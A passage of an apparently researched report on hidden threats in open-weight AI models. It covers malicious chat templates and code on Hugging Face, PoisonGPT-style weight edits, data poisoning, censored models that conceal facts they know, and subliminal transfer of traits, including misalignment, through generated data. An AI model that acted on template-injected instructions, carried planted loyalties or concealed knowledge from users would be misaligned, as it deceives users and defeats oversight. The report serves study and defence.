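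The downloads continued until the takedown. Faisal cites a November 28 check that found 2,807 downloads in total, up from Düzgün's figure of 2,428, although Faisal's headline gives the lower number as the total before the takedown.

KIberblick found that one of the timdedid models, though removed from Hugging Face, was still available on November 29 from Ollama, a service for downloading and running models locally. Its page there showed 173 downloads, and the file's digital fingerprint exactly matched that of the malicious file. Disabling a repository also does not delete files that people have already saved.

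#### How rare such templates are

Düzgün's scan found five malicious repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files, or about one in 45,000. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, or about one in 7,700. *Canary* is undated, so Hugging Face may have removed some of its 24 before November. The two projects may also count different things. *Canary* counts any template that secretly rewrites a model's answers, including by suppressing content, whereas all five of Düzgün's finds were meant to get someone to run a program. A template that only biased answers would be much closer to a hidden disposition, and a malware search might well miss it.

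### Where each attack was hidden

Of the three hiding places in a download (program code, the chat template and the weights), code accounts for nearly all the reported cases.

| Case | Hiding place | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog's finds, 2024 | Code | About 100 flagged models |
| nullifAI, February 2025 | Code | Two models |
| Reused account names, 2025 | Code, in a demonstration | No known criminal use |
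| Fake Qwen2, March 2026 | Code | 108 downloads |
| Fake OpenAI repository, May 2026 | Code | About 244,000 downloads, almost certainly inflated |
| Entry to Hugging Face, July 2026 | Code, reached through a dataset | 41 company machines |
| Qwen2 impostors, September–October 2026 | Code | Over 32,000 downloads |
| ARTEX agent, November 2026 | Code, with a further attempt through the template | No known victim |
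| Mir2k, November 2026 | Template, plus a program stored in the model file | 1,946 downloads by November 27 |
| timdedid, November 2026 | Template | 482 downloads by November 27, plus 173 on Ollama |

The ARTEX and timdedid cases used templates in different ways. The template in the ARTEX agent's first model tried to break out of the software that reads it and run code directly. The timdedid template used only ordinary template functions, adding text to a conversation and relying on the model to act on it.

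The table leaves out some reports of malware on Hugging Face because the attackers used the site only as free file storage. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) describes fake phone security apps that used files stored there. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, found an attacker keeping stolen data in private datasets. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (December 2026) reported 3,501 Spaces promoting fake video game cheats. These campaigns put phone users, programmers and gamers at risk, whether or not they used AI models.

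None of the attacks in the table involves a disposition planted in a model's weights. The closest case is a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security, which edited the parameters of an open model, GPT-J, so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon. Mithril uploaded the edited model, which it called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under an account name one letter away from the real developer's. This showed that someone could put such a model on the Hub, but nobody had to discover it because Mithril announced what it had done.

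Where the malicious code is hidden also limits how far these attacks could spread. A fake model with no parameters cannot be fine-tuned into new models. Mir2k's trojan would survive in an exact copy of the file, but software that loads the model and saves a new version would normally leave the trojan out, because it never reads that part of the file. The attacks therefore reach only people who get a copy of the attacker's own files. A behavioral tendency in the weights could also reach users of fine-tuned versions, provided it survived fine-tuning.

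### What incident reports would miss

The investigators found these cases through clues that a planted behavioral tendency would not leave. HiddenLayer recognized a web address that appeared in two sets of uploads. JFrog read the agent's stolen keys, and Pluto Security found a careless attacker's backup files. Düzgün's scan looked for extra data in model files and read 572,184 chat templates as text. A model that has learned to favor one company's products, for example, contacts no suspicious server and contains no extra program.

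The November scan covered every public model on the site, but it was a static check of files. It would not have detected a tendency planted in a model's weights, and the repair tool would have kept that tendency in the cleaned copy.

The absence of reports means little when attacks are hard to detect. Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of detecting each upload of malicious code. The chance of missing all of three such uploads would be one in a thousand, so an absence of reports would be strong evidence that few existed. If they had only a 1% chance of detecting each planted disposition, they would miss all of 50 on the Hub about 60% of the time. These rates are invented, but the real detection rate is surely much lower for planted dispositions than for malicious code.

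Victims are also less likely to complain. A person whose passwords are stolen may notice strange logins, and an administrator may notice a cryptocurrency miner using computing power. The bicycle retailer in the Alder example would notice only that customers asked for fewer refunds, and might welcome the change. Anyone who did notice the model's behavior would probably report it as bias rather than as a security incident.

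There may also be few cases to find. The attackers in these reports mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power, and malicious code can get them immediately. A hidden behavioral tendency takes more work to plant and may not benefit the attacker for a long time. Incident reports cannot show whether attackers rarely try to plant one or are rarely detected.

The history of template attacks suggests that an absence of cases may not last. Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that someone could hide instructions in a GGUF chat template, and Fogel and colleagues tested the method on 18 models in 2026. Düzgün recounts this earlier work and reports that the method moved from the laboratory to real attacks with the November models, 16 months after Pillar's demonstration. More than three years have passed since PoisonGPT without a confirmed attack of that kind, but nobody has searched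 the Hub's weights the way Düzgün searched its templates.

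## Undisclosed tendencies in released models and planted public data

Researchers have, however, tested individual models closely and found that some behave in ways their developers had not announced. No published test shows that a developer planted such a tendency to harm users. The results give an idea of how large an undisclosed tendency can be in a widely used model and whether the tendency carries over to models built from that one.

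### Less secure code from DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. In November, the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) probably considers sensitive. For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers took 50 coding tasks and added an irrelevant phrase about whom the code was for, such as a company in Taiwan. They tried 121 variants of each task, including one with no phrase, and ran each variant five times, for 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a human's grades on 85 answers.

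R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without an added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

The Tibet figure is also based on few answers. Each variant produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them, about 20 more than expected at the usual rate. A gap that large between two groups of 250 would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so testing 120 phrases would produce a few such gaps by chance alone. CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. A pattern across related subjects is better evidence than one percentage, but the article does not include the rate for each phrase or any mention of a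 correction for testing so many.

The refusals are more convincing. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often planned the code in detail there, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights instead of DeepSeek's app, so an outside filter can't explain the refusals.

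CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow party positions also taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation, and its article contains no reply from DeepSeek. The flaws look more like an accident than sabotage. In one example, the code was supposed to be in the programming language PHP but was not even valid PHP. A saboteur would presumably want working code with a weakness they could find again.

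### Political answers and the rules behind them

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The question set had 190 items, according to the security news site iHLS. The absolute rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones.

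CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have missed most of the tendency. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Its 2026 reports on two newer Chinese models, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, give no political score.

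None of these publications quotes a developer's response to the political findings. The DeepSeek announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", so the evaluator is not neutral.

It is unclear whether the tendency is growing. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that ideological alignment with the CCP deepens with every new model. The CAISI scores can't be used to test this claim, and other results are mixed. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese and other models hundreds of questions and found that some Chinese models do criticize the government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. But when the German company Aleph Alpha tested models on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot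 gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

Ordinary training policy best explains these answers. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, describe the technical requirements that China published in February 2024 for AI services offered to its public. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of prohibited questions, and no more than 5% of a set that it is supposed to answer. Developers therefore deliberately train models to refuse, but mainly so that they are allowed to operate in China. The effect on foreign companies that download the weights may be incidental. Remler argues that such models are a risk "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

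### What censored models conceal

A user who knows about these rules will expect refusals but may not expect confident false answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied such answers in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They generated 960 questions on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, kept those that one of the models answered least accurately, and used 90 of those as the test. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored American model.

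The smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts in ten attempts per question, and 73% after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to China. Those examples did not contain the missing facts, so the model must already have had them. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square", but that description would be wrong for these two models. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3 answered badly, so the percentages do not describe its usual behavior. The paper includes no response from Alibaba.

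Larger models behaved similarly, with DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all scoring below 30 out of 100 for honesty on the same questions. The censored Qwen3 models were good at spotting falsehoods in their own answers when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. This points to trained concealment rather than ignorance, but it doesn't show who wanted the concealment or why.

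### A chatbot that looked up its owner's opinions

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's American company xAI, searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch reproduced the behavior on other controversial topics. Howard's count covers one question and has no comparison model, so it doesn't show how often Grok 4 did this.

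xAI answered within days. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, the company said that when someone asked the model what it "thought", Grok 4 inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk and went looking for their positions. xAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats what appears to be this case as a precedent for models that secretly serve someone. The precedent is imperfect because the behavior was visible to users. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes the model's displayed reasoning, which mentioned "alignment with Elon Musk's view". xAI's account of an accident is plausible, since a model designed to promote Musk's opinions covertly would hardly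 have listed its sources, but something in Grok 4's training could still have made the inference more likely. xAI could also correct the model for every user at once because it ran on xAI's own servers, which a developer can't do once users have downloaded a model.

### Do derivatives keep the tendency?

Ito and Takaguchi asked 300 sensitive questions in Chinese to 17 Chinese models, four Japanese models fine-tuned from the Chinese model Qwen, and four Western models. The Chinese models refused or hedged 40.7% of the time, the Japanese models 11.7%, and the Western models 5.8%. About a sixth of the gap between the Chinese and Western models therefore remained in the Japanese models.

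These averages don't quite compare derivatives with their base models, because the Chinese average includes models from three other families. The paper doesn't name the derivatives or, in these averages, match each one with its own base. A single model with a high refusal rate among the four could account for most of the difference. The paper also detects refusals by searching for stock phrases in answers cut off at 100 tokens, which would miss a fluent answer that repeated the official position.

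The smaller models that DeepSeek itself trained on R1's writing allow a closer comparison, but the results conflict. CrowdStrike found that its results for R1 largely held for one of these models, based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, which often showed even more extreme biases. Casademunt and colleagues considered the same model for their study but dropped it because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1 did. These findings could both be right, since CrowdStrike studied insecure code while Casademunt and colleagues studied false political answers, and a model trained on R1's writing need not acquire all of R1's tendencies to the same degree. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues as evidence that R1's political censorship also passes to models distilled from it.

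The American company CTGT found no transfer of censorship in a different pairing. It trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS on finance material produced with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by the company's founder as cgorlla, describes 152 matched pairs of questions, one about China and one about something similar elsewhere, such as the famines of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four AI judges scored the answers out of 100. On the core political questions, the teacher's scores for the two halves of a pair differed by 45 points. Every student stayed within one point of its base model.

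The experiment tested only whether censorship can pass between models from different families through unrelated finance work, using training text that contained nothing about China. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the result undercuts one of the US government's main worries about Chinese models. A dataset of DeepSeek's political answers would teach those answers directly. CTGT also sells distilled models, though it says these do not use Chinese models. DeepSeek did not respond to Albergotti's request for comment.

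A smaller result from Casademunt and colleagues suggests the opposite. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on a standard set of chat examples made it more truthful about censored topics, but fine-tuning it on DeepSeek's answers to the same chat questions made it less truthful. Qwen3 already had the tendency, so DeepSeek's answers may have strengthened it without being able to create it. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher model with a Qwen student model next.

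People can also try to remove the tendency. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes fine-tunes of R1 that refuse fewer political questions and still reason well. However, Casademunt and colleagues cite work by Rager and colleagues showing that refusals in line with CCP positions persist even in "decensored" versions, so that label is not enough to establish that the censorship is gone.

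### Text planted on the public web

Someone without access to a developer's training process can still publish text and hope that models absorb it. A chatbot with web search may retrieve a planted page while answering and repeat its content. The model's weights do not change, and the problem ends when the search service blocks the page. But if the page ends up in training data, it can alter the weights. Deleting the page later does not undo that, and anyone who downloads or fine-tunes the model gets the altered weights.

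The best-known suspected attempt to plant public data is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages and seem to have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the claims, and 56 linked to the network's pages. In a later test of four chatbots, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates, with 5% of answers repeating disinformation and 8% referring to the network. They attributed these answers mainly to a lack of reliable sources on the topics.

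The links are evidence that the models retrieved the pages through web search. An answer without a link could come from either search or training data, and neither test distinguished between the two. To tell them apart, a tester would have to switch off web search and compare models trained before and after the pages appeared. The motive is also uncertain. Publishing huge numbers of pages that almost no one reads suggests that they were meant for machines, but they could also have been meant to raise rankings in ordinary search results.

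There is better evidence that models learned from Chinese state media during training. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, summarizes a study in *Nature* that found its content in CulturaX, an open training dataset. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models also reproduced distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%, which suggests they had trained on it.

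The researchers then tested the effect directly by training Meta's Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 state-scripted news examples. They chose this model because its original training data had contained little or no Chinese state media. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time, which shows that training on text alone can create the tendency, without web search. The researchers could not repeat this experiment on closed models, but they found that GPT-4o's answers were more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 84% of the time, and Claude Opus's 88.2% of the time. Other differences between Chinese and English text might contribute to that result.

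Beijing certainly meant to influence the readers of its media, but as Osmonbekov notes, the study does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models. Developers who collect large amounts of Chinese text will pick up state media whether or not anyone planted it for them.

### Why behavior rarely reveals the cause

American models sometimes refuse in similar ways, although Chinese law does not require them to. Osmonbekov also reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick made every requested protest flyer about Donald Trump and none of the five about Xi Jinping. One of its refusals included the statement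 that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Meta declined to comment.

A tester who saw only refusals to criticize Xi could not tell whether they came from a Chinese legal duty, an American company's caution about local laws, or patterns in the training text. The general problem can be put as a rule for updating beliefs:

odds of intent after the test = odds before × P(behavior if intended) / P(behavior if not)

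If both explanations predict the behavior equally well, the fraction is 1 and the test doesn't change the odds. Running it 30,000 times measures the behavior more precisely but still doesn't change the odds. Behavior helps distinguish the explanations only when they predict different things, so R1's broken code is some evidence against sabotage, while a single exploitable flaw that appeared only for one organization would be evidence for it.

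Examining a model's internals has the same limitation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it links to alignment with the Chinese government. Such a feature can help explain how a model produces its answers, but it could come from deliberate training or from a large amount of state media in the training data. Open-weight releases usually don't include the training records that might show which.

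## Theory and experiments on traits carried by generated data

In a controlled experiment, researchers know where a tendency came from because they planted it. Several groups have used such experiments to study steps like the one from Alder to Birch-Service in the invented chain, where only text passes from one model to another. A student model will imitate the refund conversations it trains on, but it is much less obvious what happens if someone first deletes every conversation that mentions refunds.

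### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can reach the student anyway. They gave a trait to a copy of an ordinary language model, the teacher, either by fine-tuning it or by adding a standing instruction. In the best-known version, the instruction told the teacher to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random-looking numbers, and a filter removed every answer that was not a plain list in the required format. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, which contained no words. The student never received the instruction.

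A student model trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the later journal version, reports the size of the effect in an OpenAI GPT-4.1 model. Students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, but the control students trained on the same kind of list, so the gap must come from the teacher's trait.

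Cloud and colleagues got the same result when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems. They also tested a more worrying trait, broad misalignment. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. Students of such a teacher became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the training data. In the mathematics version, they kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. Students of ordinary teachers did not become misaligned.

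The researchers checked whether the filters had missed signs of the traits. Language models could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data, and the researchers found no sign of them in the many examples they read themselves. Changing the student model gave better evidence that the filters had not missed anything. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a generally meaningful hint about owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn from it too.

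GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version of the work, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore gives the condition for transmission as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

This condition would protect many of the models downstream of a shared dataset. Alder and Birch come from different laboratories, so Birch-Service should not have acquired Alder's tendency once the refund conversations were gone. CTGT's failure to transfer DeepSeek's censorship to GPT-OSS through finance material is consistent with this. Developers who fine-tune a model on text written by a version of that same model are the most exposed. Because a large share of new derivatives are built on Qwen, such matches are more likely than if developers spread their work over many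 families, although Qwen's 271 base models are not all interchangeable.

### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step in imitating the teacher moves the student toward it, whatever data the teacher produces.

Let d be the list of changes to the shared parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of sensitivities, which records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. The student now takes one small step of gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error fastest. With the squared difference in outputs as the error, the student's parameters change in proportion to

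JᵀJd

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step leads toward the teacher, multiply each entry by the matching entry of d and add up the products. A positive total means that the step points at least partly in the teacher's direction. The total is

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is a squared length and so can never be negative.

For example, a model with two parameters and one output might have J = (1, 2) and d = (3, −1), so Jd = 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The student's step is then proportional to (1, 2), whose dot product with d is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, which equals |Jd|². If the student moves by (0.1, 0.2), its distance from the teacher falls from about 3.16 to 3.14.

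This argument holds whatever the data means. Number lists and essays about owls differ only in their J. A language model usually learns from sampled text instead of exact outputs, so it follows the direction only on average, but the average has the same sign.

Moving toward the teacher does not guarantee that the student acquires the teacher's trait, partly because the movement can be zero. In the example, if d = (2, −1), then Jd = 0, so the teacher's output matches the student's and the student learns nothing.

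Even a student that does move can move away from the teacher's trait. In the worked example, the teacher lowered the second parameter by 1, but the student's step raises it. If the trait gets stronger as the second parameter falls, this step weakens it in the student, even though the student gets closer to the teacher overall. The same step would strengthen a trait that depended on the first parameter instead.

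*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) works out this condition in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that nobody trains. The teacher learns to recognize digits, and the student then imitates only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student then recognizes digits far better than chance without having seen one, because both sets of outputs depend on the same earlier layers. This works only if the imitation step lines up with parameter changes that affect digit recognition. The alignment is automatic if the teacher learned its task in a single gradient step from the initial parameters it shares with the student, but real teachers take many steps, which break the symmetry that the proof relies on.

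The student takes many steps as well, so *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the theorem as a statement about what happens near the shared start. A larger change in the teacher at first gives the student a clearer signal, but beyond some point the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested the later steps in a digit-recognition network and concluded that gradient alignment persists and helps transmit the trait. Such a network is very different from a language model, so the theorem is best read as showing that transfer is possible, and experiments are needed to measure how strong it is.

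### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about what in a list of numbers carries a preference for owls. The earliest proposed explanation was token entanglement. A language model computes the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so it cannot adjust each token independently. Making "owl" more likely may also make an unrelated token such as "087" slightly more likely. A teacher model with this preference would then write "087" slightly too often, and a student model that learned to write "087" more often would also become more likely to write "owl".

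Entanglement may contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after restricting training to tokens that were not entangled. Schrodi and colleagues pointed instead to divergence tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a lion-loving teacher would write the same next token at most positions in a list, and the student learns most of the trait from the few positions where they would write different ones. This locates the signal but does not explain why training on a divergent number should make a student prefer owls.

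Blank and colleagues tried to explain this transfer with steering vectors. As a model processes text, it produces lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that someone adds to these activations to push the model toward a certain behavior. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher model much like a steering vector, and that the student model learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote the data, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the trait-related behavior disappeared.

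Their account also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, the ones a steering vector could make a model prefer were generally the ones a student could learn to prefer from numbers. In Qwen2.5, steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer them either. The account also explains why the models must share a base, since different models represent the same concept by different directions in their activations.

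Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report results that are hard to reconcile with this. When they gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector, the student copied the vector. When they used an instruction, as in the original experiment, students acquired the preference at least as well but showed no matching vector. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams derived their vectors differently. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction itself, whereas Hadley and Gultepe asked the model to talk about each animal, and a student might copy one vector and not the other.

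Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the parameters that teacher and student shared, and transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Meta's Llama. If transfer had relied on meaningful associations in the numbers, such as nine with a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. They conclude that accidental structure in the shared parameters plays a key role, which would explain why people and other models cannot detect the trait in the data.

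The fourth explanation, log-linearity, comes from Aden-Ali and colleagues' *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). It approximates the probability that a model gives response r to question q under instruction s by

log p(r | q, s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(q, r)

Here ψ(s) and φ(q, r) are lists of numbers that represent the instruction and the question and response, respectively, and the dot again means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A response unrelated to owls may still have a slightly positive product with the instruction to love owls. If the product is positive for most examples in a dataset, their effects add up.

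A tendency could be invisible in each example but strong across a dataset. Suppose each example pushes the student an average of 0.01 units toward a trait, plus a random push of about 1 unit in either direction. After 100 examples, the steady pushes add up to 1 unit and the random ones to about 10, so the trait is undetectable. After a million examples, the steady pushes add up to 10,000 units and the random ones to only about 1,000. According to lecture notes from MIT, on this view the data mostly amplify tendencies the model already had rather than teach it anything entirely new.

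Unlike the other explanations, log-linearity implies that a dataset shared on a hub could influence models unrelated to the one that generated it, if φ is similar across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which is mainly about recovering unknown traits, reports such transfer for preference data, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. These explanations may well describe different effects grouped under one name, since number lists can carry little except model-specific accidents, while ordinary prose can slightly favor a subject in many ways.

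### How reliably the effect appears

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) repeated the animal experiment and confirmed its result in Qwen2.5. It also tested preferences for actors and politicians, a version in which the teacher wrote chess moves, and Ministral, a model from Mistral.

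The strength of the transfer varied widely by model, trait and task. Qwen students named Donald Trump as their favorite politician about 78% of the time after training on data from a teacher that favored him, compared with 0.06% for the control. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and transfer was stronger through numbers than through chess moves. But some Qwen students named elephants, dogs or tigers less often after training on data from teachers that favored those animals. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none for any trait or task.

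The Qwen students also became worse at answering questions. In the animal experiment, the share of valid one-word answers fell from about 99% to about 50%, and many of the other responses did not properly answer the question. A developer who tested such a model would probably notice a problem, even without guessing the cause.

van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that Ministral's resistance means the problem may be avoidable. That is possible, but they used one set of training choices, and other work shows that these choices can make the effect appear or disappear. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. After full fine-tuning, a student named cats as its favorite 3% of the time. With the smallest possible adapter, in which the table B has a single column, the figure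 was 87%.

Small adapters transferred the preference more strongly than full fine-tuning, even though they can change the model less. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on change favors simple solutions, and that liking cats is a simpler change than memorizing thousands of lists. Full fine-tuning also produced a strong preference when the data contained 500,000 different lists, but repeating a small set many times did not have the same effect. The 87% figure is close to an upper limit, because the researchers reported results for each adapter size at the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that gave the strongest transfer. Still, adapters make up about 70% of the Qwen derivatives recorded on Hugging Face, so the more susceptible training method is also the more common one.

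Some researchers had argued that subliminal learning was merely a by-product of adapters, and Blank and colleagues had argued that it required an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Feng and colleagues contradicted both claims by obtaining the effect without adapters or an adaptive optimizer. The effect also occurs in models that process images. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for animals and faces can pass through numbers produced in an unrelated visual task, though how well they pass again varies widely by preference and model.

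### Transfer without a shared base

The rule that teacher and student must share a base model has also weakened. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small research models that differ in their starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. They trained two of the models themselves because the published models meant to differ only in their starting parameters did not. They repeated the number-list experiment many thousands of times and counted the runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

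| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

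Every row is well above chance, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. But the table leaves out the less successful runs, and the typical effect between unrelated models is tiny. A few runs showed large effects, with a rise of up to 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither property. Many of the strongest results came after very long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The original finding therefore holds as a matter of degree, since a shared base makes transfer much stronger and a developer would usually see little or nothing without one.

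Tang and colleagues found that models also differ in which features of the data transmit the trait. They replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only the overall frequency of each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across GPT-4.1 nano's answers removed most of the effect. Screening based only on number frequencies would therefore work for some teachers but not others.

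A shared base model matters much less when the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities. In experiments with this form of distillation, the student generated the text and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of unrelated models. In 13 of the 30, the effect was stronger than with a teacher made from the student's own base. The mechanism is easier to explain here, because a teacher with this preference gives "bear" a higher probability even when the text never mentions one. Removing animal names from the comparison of teacher and student probabilities sharply reduced the transfer. Datasets on hubs normally contain only text, so this result applies to people who download a checkpoint and use it as a teacher.

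### Biases carried by ordinary-looking text

Nobody uploads lists of random numbers to train a customer-service model. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, a study from the South Korean university KAIST, tested social stereotypes and more realistic text. They fine-tuned models on stories, code and mathematics that contained no explicit reference to the group concerned, then measured bias with BBQ, a standard test. BBQ asks questions such as who probably committed a crime, without giving enough information to answer, so "unknown" is the only correct answer. The score is

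bias score = β × (1 − accuracy) × 100

where β measures how strongly the model leans toward the stereotyped answer. A model with β of 0.5 that answers 60% of the questions correctly scores 20.

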